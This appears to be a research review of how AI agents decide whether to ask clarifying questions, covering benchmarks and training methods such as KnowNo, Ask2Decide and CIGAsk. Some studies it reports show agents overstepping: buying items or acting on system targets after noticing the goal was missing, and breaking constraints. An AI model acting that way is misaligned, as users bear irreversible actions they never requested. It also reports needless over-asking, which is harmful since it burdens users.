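SAGE-Agent penalizes questions about parameters it has already asked about. A first question about a parameter has no penalty, but the agent asks it only if the expected gain is at least a tenth of the best call's current score. On ambiguous requests in five areas, such as travel and stock trading, the system with GPT-4o made 60% of the required tool calls correctly and asked 1.4 questions per task. The best competing method got 56% of the calls right with 2.6 questions, and a version of Kobalczyk and colleagues' method got 46% right with 3.4. SAGE-Agent still asked an average of 1.1 questions when the request was already complete.

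Its score is the probability of making the call the user intended. This is close to a success forecast, but it treats every wrong call as equally bad. Not knowing which of eight colours the user wants for a chart lowers the score more than not knowing whether to pause a subscription or end it permanently, although wrongly ending the subscription is much harder to undo than picking the wrong colour.

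Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, come closest to comparing success forecasts with and without a piece of information. They study lookups and tests, not questions to users, but the arithmetic is the same. In their question-answering task, a model can answer from memory or first retrieve a document, and retrieving multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a discount between 0.1 and 0.65. The best rule is to retrieve if:

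discount × P(correct after retrieval) ≥ P(correct from memory)

Qwen3-8B answered 58% of questions correctly when it always retrieved. With a discount of 0.5, it should therefore retrieve when its chance of answering from memory is below about 29%.

The rule depends on a reliable forecast, but the model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.62. Ding and colleagues corrected it with a curve fitted to past results, which reduced the error to 0.03, and put the corrected number in the prompt. The average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293, compared with 0.226 for never retrieving and 0.213 for always retrieving. The improvement is small. The rule also uses one average for success after retrieval, so it doesn't account for questions where a document would help unusually much or little.

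In a simpler puzzle, the model had to find a prize in one of three boxes and could check a box before choosing, but each check carried a penalty. It followed the best strategy in 94% of cases when it was given the probability that each box held the prize, compared with 23% when it wasn't. The model could weigh the penalty once it had the probabilities, but it rarely worked them out for itself.

All of these methods plan only one question ahead. Sometimes an answer is useful only in combination with the next one, so an ideal agent would plan a series of questions. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts step by step while the true state of the world stays hidden. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) treats the task the user really wants as the hidden state. The agent sees only the conversation,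 and at every turn it either continues talking or commits to a task.

After each turn, the researchers ask the agent in a separate thread to rank 15 candidate tasks, one of which is the real one. One of their measures adds about 0.11 for each place the real task moves up in the final ranking and subtracts 0.02 for each turn. By that measure, a question is worth asking if it is expected to move the real task up by at least a fifth of a place on average.

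Dai and colleagues tested fourteen models with simulated users who began with vague requests. On average, the models ranked the right task first for 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional assignments and 32% of terminal tasks, compared with 7% for guessing. People in the same role reached 48%. Each model tended to stop after a similar number of turns whatever the kind of task. GPT-5.4 committed to an answer within about two turns in all three areas, and its uncertainty about shopping tasks hardly fell during the conversation. Qwen3.5-9B talked for six to nine turns but still identified only 16% of shopping tasks. A model that weighed the value of another question would presumably vary its stopping point more between kinds of task. The models ran with little or no reasoning, which may have made such weighing less likely.

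### The conformal rule

In KnowNo, an older robotics system from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a robot asks whenever more than one action remains plausible, without estimating the value of the question. If someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, a language model lists up to four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and assigns a probability to each.

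Those probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to set the threshold below which it ignores an action. The researchers collect 400 example situations and label the correct action in each. For an error rate of 15%, the basic method sets the threshold so that the correct action's probability reaches it in 341 of the 400. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose probability reaches the threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

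KnowNo guarantees that, at least 85% of the time, the actions the robot keeps will include the correct one, even if the model's probabilities are poor. With a poor model, the robot keeps more actions and asks for help more often. In a kitchen experiment with the same 85% target, it asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5. The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples, the person answers correctly, and the robot perceives the scene and carries out its actions reliably. In a food-sorting experiment with a target of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked at least once in 92% of them.

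The conformal rule has one advantage over information gain because it counts plausible actions, so an unknown fact that doesn't affect the action, such as the data centre, never triggers a question. But it ignores how much the choice matters. A robot unsure which side of a bowl to place a block on will ask, even if the user barely cares. If it assigns a 95% probability to the plastic bowl and 5% to the metal one, and 5% is below the threshold, it will use the microwave without asking, although a mistake could start a fire. A calculation of value could reverse both decisions, but it would need probabilities and estimates of how much each mistake matters, which the conformal rule doesn't require.

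### Puzzles with one missing fact

Testing whether a model can find the missing fact that matters is easiest when there is only one. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) removed a necessary fact from logic puzzles, block-stacking plans and school mathematics problems, then asked models to pick the right question from a list. OpenAI's o1-preview was right on 98% of mathematics problems written as equations and 91% of those written in words, but only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. The best model on planning reached 47%. A simple search program that worked backwards through ten layers of possibilities solved 99.8% of the logic problems and 94% of the planning problems.

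In some of the planning problems, the agent doesn't know the full starting position, but the shortest plan is the same whatever the missing facts are. The correct choice is then "No questions needed". These cases are a small-scale test of whether a model can distinguish missing facts that would change the plan from those that wouldn't.

A model that can solve a problem when given all the facts may still fail to ask for the right one when it is missing. When Li and colleagues kept only problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's accuracy at choosing the right question rose from 47% to 54% on planning problems but stayed at 37% on logic problems. In a mixed set where "not sure" was the right response to 42% of planning problems, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave that response to between 0.7% and 4.6% of them.

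These models are now old, and they picked from a multiple-choice list, so they didn't have to find the unknowns themselves. A newer test, Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When*, extends the idea to several questions in a row, with 5,251 problems in areas including biology and medicine.

### Plans that depend on what a person knows

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark that measures how much different missing facts matter in real planning. Its 43 tasks include routing vehicles, assigning nurses and scheduling aircraft. The agent receives a short request and some incomplete or outdated records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has facts about today that the records lack. The agent can question the operator and use an optimisation program, and it is told that its first plan will count.

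The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so that an agent can't collect every constraint at once by asking "any other constraints?" In one task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return to the depot, but today it must be back by 10:00. The agent learns this only if it asks about that vehicle.

To find out how much a fact matters, the researchers compute its regret. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible, 1 if it can't be carried out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best. For a single missing fact:

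regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

The regret of a missing fact is the most that the safest plan can lose, whether or not the fact holds. For an agent that knows only the records, the earlier return time has a regret of 0.353, because a plan that works with either return time drives 35% further than necessary if the vehicle has until 11:40. Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't use probabilities, so an unlikely road closure counts as much as a likely one. But both measures are zero if the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds, which is the property that matters most here.

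A fact can have zero regret and still change the forecast. In a task about blending sweets, today's best possible profit is $2,800. With the old price of glucose syrup it would be $3,250, but the best blend would be the same, so the new price has zero regret. The price of maltose changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093. An agent needs only the maltose price to choose a blend, but it needs both prices to forecast the profit.

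Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. Once the agent has all the other facts in the ride-sharing task, the regret of the earlier return time falls from 0.353 to 0.007, while the regret of a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent that valued each question separately at the start would see no value in asking about the ride limit.

Many of the decisive facts have a "twin", a similar fact about another object that leaves the best plan unchanged. For example, Vehicle 2 also has a new return time, but it makes no difference. An agent that asks about everything will uncover decisive facts and twins at similar rates, but one that works out what could change its plan should find more of the decisive ones.

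| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given | Decisive facts uncovered | Twins uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

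When the agents received every fact at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were infeasible, so most of the loss came from missing information. This is much stronger evidence than the coding benchmarks provide that success depends on facts the agent lacks, but the researchers designed these tasks to depend on such facts.

The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39–52% of the decisive facts and 32–41% of the twins, so their questions were only slightly better than indiscriminate ones at finding decisive facts. On the 17 larger tasks in the main set, they showed no such preference. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task and uncovered 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins. The agents had an optimisation program and could have used it to test, for instance, whether an earlier return for either vehicle would change the route. Tang and colleagues suggest an agent that ranks its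 questions by regret as a next step.

Results after feedback can hide poor questions, so a test that scored only the final plan would have missed most of the difference in how well the models asked. The operator could reject a plan, and the agent could then revise it up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. The other three models started with losses between 0.60 and 0.82 and finished between 0.42 and 0.45.

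The number of replies an agent needs to get a missing fact also depends on the operator. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They weren't experts, so the researchers gave them notes with the hidden facts and a check on each plan. When the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model playing the operator with a simple prompt did this in 7% of its replies. If each reply independently had those chances of omitting the fact, an agent would need an average of 1.8 replies to get it from a person and 1.1 from the simulated operator.

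With people, 33% of first plans and 8% of final plans were infeasible. With the simple simulated operator, 48% and 6% were, so the simulation made the agent look worse at asking and slightly better at recovering. The researchers then built a second simulated operator that copies the rates at which people reject, hint and explain, and it withheld the correcting fact in 48% of such replies. The results in the table use this second operator. In a separate comparison on 24 tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible 16 times with the second operator and 14 times with the simple one, but only once or twice when the operator gave every fact at the start.

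## Noticing a gap without asking about it

An agent that rarely asks questions, such as GLM-5.3 Flash on Ask2Decide's planning tasks, may be missing gaps in the request or noticing them and carrying on anyway. An agent that misses gaps has to get better at judging requests, but one that notices them already knows enough to ask, or at least to lower its forecast of success. An agent that does ask also has to know when to stop asking.

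### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested recognition and asking on the same material. They took 1,000 questions from a dataset called AmbigQA, 575 of which have more than one reasonable reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. In one setting, ten models answered the questions. In another, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. For the third, a separate model read the answers from the first setting and recorded whether each one answered, refused or asked for clarification. The researchers ran everything with and without relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Five of the ten models show the range:

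| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Same, with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions (GPT-4 recognised only 15%), but none asked about more than 5% of them. The Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but no model asked more often with them. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable, though a passage about the 1982 film doesn't show which Annie the user meant.

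The first column overstates how well the models recognize ambiguity, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. If GPT-4.1 had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked needlessly about half of the clear ones. The design may also exaggerate how often the models fail to ask, because the prompt in the first setting told them to answer, and a response that covered several readings without asking anything counted as a direct answer. The models are also old, and they were answering trivia questions, not carrying out tasks.

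### Acting without a task

An experiment with agents removes most of these doubts, because the gap is obvious and the prompt explicitly allows a question. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of recorded tasks in a simulated household, science laboratory and online shop. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left everything else in place, including the agent's earlier actions and the list of available actions. Five models each responded ten times to every situation. The table shows how often the models acted instead of asking what the task was.

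| Model | Household | Laboratory | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 37% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73% | 42% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 92% | 92% |

Many of the agents had noticed that the task was missing. When DeepSeek acted, its reasoning acknowledged this at least 92% of the time in every environment. In one shopping case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal was not stated, reasoned that grey must be the right colour for the curtains because it had already selected grey, and bought them. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the gap in less than 3% of its actions, but we can't tell whether it noticed, because it typically returned only about 100 characters of reasoning, compared with about 3,000 for DeepSeek.

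Acting without asking is sometimes defensible. The earlier actions came from an agent that knew the real task, so they are evidence about the goal. Some actions are also harmless whatever the goal is. In the laboratory, about 39% of the actions DeepSeek took after acknowledging the gap did not depend on the missing details, but in the shop all 920 such actions depended on those details.

In the household, whether GPT-5.6 Sol acted depended mostly on whether the next step looked obvious. For example, if an agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. In situations like this, Sol acted 99.7% of the time. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted only 29% of the time. So Sol tended to ask when it was stuck, which is not the same as lacking information that matters.

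*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with realistic omissions. The researchers removed or blurred the goal, context or constraints of 48 computer tasks, then ran five models in four harnesses, the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, it fell by only 2 points, but the rate at which agents respected the constraints fell by 73 points. The researchers didn't answer the agents' questions, but estimated the benefit of an answer by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked with that agent's average result on the full task. By this estimate, answers would have let agents complete much of the unfinished work but would have prevented few of the constraint violations. An agent that doesn't know a file is off limits can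 finish the job without getting stuck, and may even correctly predict that it will finish.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Research on when a model should ask for help predates most of this work on agents. In *I Need Help! Evaluating LLM's Ability to Ask for Users' Support*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) had seven models translate questions into SQL, a database query language. A model could request an expert's hint, such as how to calculate a financial indicator, but the researchers warned it in the prompt that each request counted against it. When GPT-4o received a hint for every question, its accuracy rose from 31% to 51%.

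To ask well, a model had to predict its own failures. The researchers took its probability of saying "yes, I need hints" and measured how much accuracy it gained for a given number of requests. On their scale, asking at random scores 0.5. When the models saw only the question and the database's structure, four of the seven did about the same as random asking or worse, and those four still did not beat it when they wrote the query first. Seeing the result of running the query helped much more. GPT-3.5 went from 0.44 to 0.63 and GPT-4 Turbo from 0.58 to 0.66, although Llama 3 still did no better than random asking.

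After writing a query, GPT-3.5 identified its wrong answers better than chance, but the hints it requested corrected too few of them to beat asking at random. A model should not ask for a hint if it will fail even with one. Wu and colleagues concluded that recognising the need for support and making use of it are distinct abilities.

Newer agents also can't see many of the gaps until they start work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five necessary facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that must ask all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the gaps.

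Four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 5–39% when they had to ask for them. On the software tasks, the rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. These drops make the models seem worse at asking than they are, because a single unresolved gap fails the whole task. If an agent had a 61% chance of finding each of four independent gaps, it would find all four only 14% of the time.

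### Knowing when to stop

Once a conversation has begun, an agent can ask when it should answer or answer when it should ask. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,020 ambiguous requests for *ClarifyMT-Bench* and continued each one with six kinds of simulated user, producing 6,120 dialogues. One kind of user answers precisely and another refuses to answer. The other four give replies that are vague, off topic, contradictory or factually wrong. At each turn, the model must either ask a question or answer the request. It should generally answer after a reply from either of the first two kinds of user and ask again after a reply from any of the other four.

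On average, the ten models chose correctly 77% of the time on the first turn, 54% on the second and 49% on the third. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards answering too early. That fits Qwen2.5-7B, which was right with 97% of precise users but only 37–60% of users of the four difficult kinds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. It was right with 92–96% of the difficult users but only 37% of the precise ones and 36% of those who refused, often asking again when it already had its answer or was not going to get one. The fall over the turns is also partly due to the design, because only the difficult users reach a third turn.

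Counting correct decisions doesn't show what the extra questions cost. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, gave each model a request with several possible meanings and let it ask up to five questions. The score for a conversation is:

reward = 1 if the model identifies the right meaning, otherwise 0 − cost of the model's words − penalties for unhelpful questions

Regret here is the difference between the model's reward and that of a reference planner, which is a program that knows the possible meanings and the distinctions between them. The researchers also divide regret by the planner's advantage over answering immediately, so 0 means the model matches the planner and 1 means it does no better than if it never asked.

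| Model | Right meaning | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout was right about as often as GPT-4.1 but asked nearly twice as many questions, which cancelled almost all the benefit of asking. Even Gemini gained less than half as much as the planner. K2-Think's score is not a reliable measure of how much it bothered users, because the penalty depends on how many words the model produces. In a product-search version, the best of three models did about as well as a model that recommended a product immediately.

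Less helpful users made it harder for the agent to know when to stop asking questions. When users gave contradictory replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.3 questions instead of 1.1, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. When to stop depends on whether the next reply is likely to help, so the agent has to judge the user as well as the task.

### Why agents might stay silent

The most common explanation is that training rewards immediate answers. Human raters compare responses, and a complete-looking answer may seem more helpful than a question, so models learn to answer even when they recognise an ambiguity. Su and Cardie proposed this explanation but did not test it. A direct test would compare models that differ only in whether their raters favoured questions. Reinforcement learning that rewards good questions makes models ask better ones. This shows that rewards can change the behaviour,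 but not that they caused models to answer without asking.

Benchmarks may have a similar effect. Most have no user to ask, so an agent that stops to ask a question fails the task, while one that guesses correctly one time in ten scores 10%. Trinh and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for such scores end up with agents that guess. No one has tested how much this incentive has shaped current models.

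A third cause, which Liu and colleagues partly tested, is that a model learning from recordings of completed tasks can often predict the next action from the situation alone, without using the task. They trained seven open-weight models on such recordings and found that attention to the words of the task generally declined, while attention to the current situation rose. They then swapped in a new task for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models took that action more often as training continued. One model correctly restated that it should put two phones in the safe, then put a phone in a drawer.

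They also changed the training to penalise a model when it found the recorded response about as likely under a different task. With this change, Qwen3-8B repeated unsuitable actions less often, and its average success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. This is good evidence that ordinary training can weaken the influence of the task. The experiment did not measure whether the retrained models asked more questions, so the link to models not asking is still an inference.

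Training can't be the whole explanation, because the same model asks for missing context at different rates in different harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. In *AM-Bench*, the rate of requests varied more between harnesses than between models. Some of the failure to ask must therefore come from the harness, which is much easier to change than the model.

### When silence is reasonable

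Every question takes some of the user's time, and the user may not be available for hours. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Their measure of asking combines the share of gaps an agent finds with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions, of which four are relevant, scores 14.5%.

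Even when the agent can't look up the missing fact, stating an assumption may be enough. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a client runs version A of a database. If it writes "I'm assuming version A" at the top of its plan, the client needs to reply only in the one case in ten where that is wrong, whereas a question would require a reply every time. For ambiguous trivia questions, an answer that covers both readings is usually better than asking which one the user meant, because reading an extra sentence takes less effort than replying.

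Stating an assumption helps only if the user sees it in time to object. It does not help with the grey curtains, because the agent had already bought them. Agents should therefore ask more readily when an action is hard to undo or could affect many people, but there is little sign that they do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied the instructions for 69 kinds of system-administration task, each modelled on a real incident. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. Cues about how far the damage could spread only weakly affected their behaviour.

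### Remedies that need no training

The most promising remedy gives the job of noticing gaps to a separate agent. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, removed information from the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified. In their system, one agent explores the project and edits the code, while a second agent watches the record of the work for signs of missing information. Both can use the same underlying model. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the study's June revision, gives these success rates:

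| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete description, no questions | 54.8% | – |
| Incomplete description, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Incomplete description, separate agent to detect gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full description | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude, a single agent that could ask questions recovered about two-fifths of the loss from the missing information, while a pair of agents recovered 94% of it. The single agent asked 44% of its questions in the last part of the work, when it had presumably committed to an approach. The pair asked 85% of theirs in the early and middle parts. The second agent's extra computation may account for some of the gain, but the underlying model could clearly detect gaps better than it did when working alone.

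The pair also chose well when to ask. It asked nothing on 31% of the tasks and solved 77% of those, while the agent that never asked questions solved 78%. On the tasks where the pair did ask, it solved 66%, and the other figures imply that the agent that never asked solved only about 44%. The decision to ask therefore served as a rough forecast of whether the agent would succeed unaided. Kimi was less selective. It asked on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, compared with Claude's 3.1 on the tasks where Claude asked, but had the same success rate.

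Luo and colleagues divide the work into more steps for conversations. Their system, ClarifyAgent, calls the same model five times per turn to, among other things, record which details are missing or contradictory, infer what kind of user is replying, and decide whether to ask again. ClarifyAgent raised the share of correct decisions from 71% to 88% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 58% to 88% with Qwen2.5-7B. It would probably help less with real people, because it sorts users into the same six kinds that the benchmark contains. With precise users, it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 97% to 85%.

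Changing only the prompt had much less effect. When Ta and colleagues added an explanation of good clarification to the prompt, Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward rose from 0.57 to 0.59 and its success rate barely changed. A single worked example reduced the model's questions from 1.07 to 0.95 per conversation but lowered its success rate by about two points.

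## Training agents to ask useful questions

Changing the prompt does little to improve a model's questions, so researchers have also tried training. Training requires a score for each question or conversation, and a model will learn to raise that score in any way that works, including ways its developers didn't intend.

### From ranking questions to rewarding them

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) starts from the idea that a good question is one whose likely answer would be useful. In its example, someone on a help forum has trouble configuring Ubuntu, a version of Linux. It would be useful to ask which version of Ubuntu they have, but knowing the make of their wifi card wouldn't help. Asking whether they run one exact build on one exact type of processor is too specific, because a "no" rules out very little. The paper's score for a question works like the value of information,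 except that it measures how useful the post would be after an answer instead of the chance of success.

The system learned to estimate how likely and how useful an answer would be from 77,097 forum posts, each paired with the first question asked about it and the reply. Given a new post, it found similar posts and ranked the questions people had asked there. It judged usefulness by learning which answers belonged to which posts, so a question scored well if it resembled what people tend to ask, whether or not the answer led to a solution.

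Ten experts, working in pairs, judged the candidate questions for 500 posts. They rarely agreed on the best one (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other. A model that learns to copy one person's question will therefore treat many equally good questions as wrong, which is a reason to reward a question for its effect instead.

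Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a model to ask useful questions about everyday requests, such as a recipe or career advice. They invented personas for the users, and GPT-4 wrote an ideal response for each combination of request and persona. A small model, Mistral 7B, then held ten conversations about each request with a simulated user playing the persona. The researchers kept the conversation that most raised the probability the original Mistral assigned to the ideal response, and trained the model on it. After two rounds, the model's responses beat the original's on 72% of tasks.

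Comparing responses before the user replies may favour immediate answers. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) instead simulated users who meant different things by the same words, let them reply, and preferred the question that best helped the model work out what each user had meant.

STaR-GATE gives credit to whole conversations, so a useless question in a successful conversation counts as much as the question that made it succeed. More recent methods score each question separately.

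### CIGAsk step by step

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) present CIGAsk, a method for training agents to ask useful questions. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned reward, through an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) that compares several attempts at the same task.

In one of their examples, a financial table lists a company's operating loss carryforward for 2018 and 2019. The user asks for the amount without giving a year, but means 2019, for which the correct answer is 73,260. Training on such a question goes as follows:

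1. The model makes five attempts. In each, it can ask up to three clarifying questions before it answers.
2. GPT-4o plays the user. It knows which year the user meant and replies only to what the model asks.
3. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, scores how much each reply helped.
4. The final answer earns up to 1 point for its overlap with the correct answer (a measure called F1), plus a bonus or penalty for the decision to ask.
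5. GRPO makes the better attempts more likely.

The score in step 3 is the counterfactual information gain (CIG):

CIG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

The researchers limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3 to get the question's reward. Suppose the frozen copy gives the answer 73,260 a probability of 20% without the reply. If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the user replies that it is 2019, the probability rises to 80%. The gain is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the reward is 0.42. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user repeats the request, the probability stays at 20% and the reward is zero. If a confusing reply halves the probability to 10%, the gain is −0.69, which is raised to the lower limit of −0.5, and the reward is −0.15.

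Unlike expected information gain, this score is based only on the correct answer and the reply actually received. A reply that raised the frozen copy's confidence in the 2018 figure would reduce the copy's uncertainty, but the question would still lose points.

CIG can't teach a model to start asking, because it scores only questions that the model has already asked. The bonus in step 4 does that, using labels in the training data that mark each user's question as ambiguous or clear:

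| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If the model thinks there is a probability p that a user's question is ambiguous, asking earns an average bonus of 0.3 × (2p − 1) and not asking earns −0.3p. Asking is better whenever p is above one-third, even before counting any improvement in the answer, so the scheme favours asking. If correctly not asking also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one-half.

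Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text, with Qwen2.5-7B as the model:

| Version of the model | F1 | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt makes it ask every time | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt lets it choose | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
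| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without CIG | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without either | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |

The bonus mainly determines how often the model asks, and CIG makes the questions more useful. But nearly half of the full method's improvement over training on examples came from rewarding correct answers alone, which produced hardly any questions. Comparing only the first row with the full method would therefore overstate how much the questions helped.

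The model also asked many needless questions. Only about 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, about three in five of the questions that CIGAsk tried to clarify were already clear. When the same method was applied to another model, Gemma 2 9B, that model asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones, with an F1 of 0.77. The reward therefore does not inevitably lead to so many needless questions.

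Freezing the scorer seems to matter. When the model in training scored its own questions, F1 fell to 0.61 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous cases. Li and colleagues attribute this to a reward that shifts as the model changes. F1 was 0.74 without any CIG, so an unstable score may be worse than not using one. But each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

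### Other things to reward

CIGAsk needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training question. Other methods need different information and teach somewhat different habits.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) takes exam-style questions and uses a language model to remove or blur details that determine the answer. For example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. The missing details form a checklist, or rubric, for both training and the paper's benchmark, AskBench. Before the last turn, the model's reward is 1 for asking about everything on the checklist, 0.8 for asking about part of it, −0.8 for asking about none of it, and −2 for answering too early. On the last turn, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and −2 for asking another question.

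After this training, Qwen2.5-7B obtained every missing detail before answering in 68% of cases, up from 21%. Its accuracy on incomplete questions rose from 33% to 62%. Part of that gain may not come from asking questions, because its accuracy on complete medical exam questions also rose, from 65% to 94%. Many of the missing details were not essential to the answer, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 57% accuracy on the incomplete questions while obtaining all the details only 12% of the time.

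**Relevance and answerability.** In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first studied which questions to reward. They removed different kinds of information from 700 software problem descriptions, and a coding agent's success rate fell from 44% to 24%. Error details, such as a record of where the program crashed, were most strongly associated with success, although the estimates were too imprecise to rank the kinds of information firmly. They also compared questions the full description could answer with questions it couldn't. A user can share an error message or a Python version, but probably doesn't know the order in which a program's internal components run.

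They then trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,000 other problems. The reward for a set of questions is:

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

The first three terms are the share of questions that the description doesn't already answer, the share that are not generic or repetitive, and the share that the full description can answer. Relevance gives more weight to the kinds of information associated with success. The checks run in that order, and a set of questions that fails one check earns nothing from later checks. Otherwise, a question that the description already answers would count as answerable.

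The trained model, CLARITI, asks its questions before a separate agent starts work. It recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information. The agent solved 36.8% of 250 problems with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three problems. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per problem, while GPT-5 asked 5.1, and 26% of CLARITI's questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. By the researchers' measure, only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable, so CLARITI seems to have matched GPT-5 with roughly one useful reply per problem instead of two.

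Removing answerability from the reward cut the success rate to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% of an agent that received no answers. Removing relevance cut it to 32.0%. Training on the 3,000 examples alone gave a success rate of 24.2%.

**Rewarding question quality.** In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) train a model to help users make bookings, such as for hotels and trains. They measure whether the model completes the booking but do not reward it for doing so. One part of the reward is for putting its reasoning and question in the required format. The other is for the question's quality, which Claude Sonnet 4 judges by criteria such as relevance and clarity.

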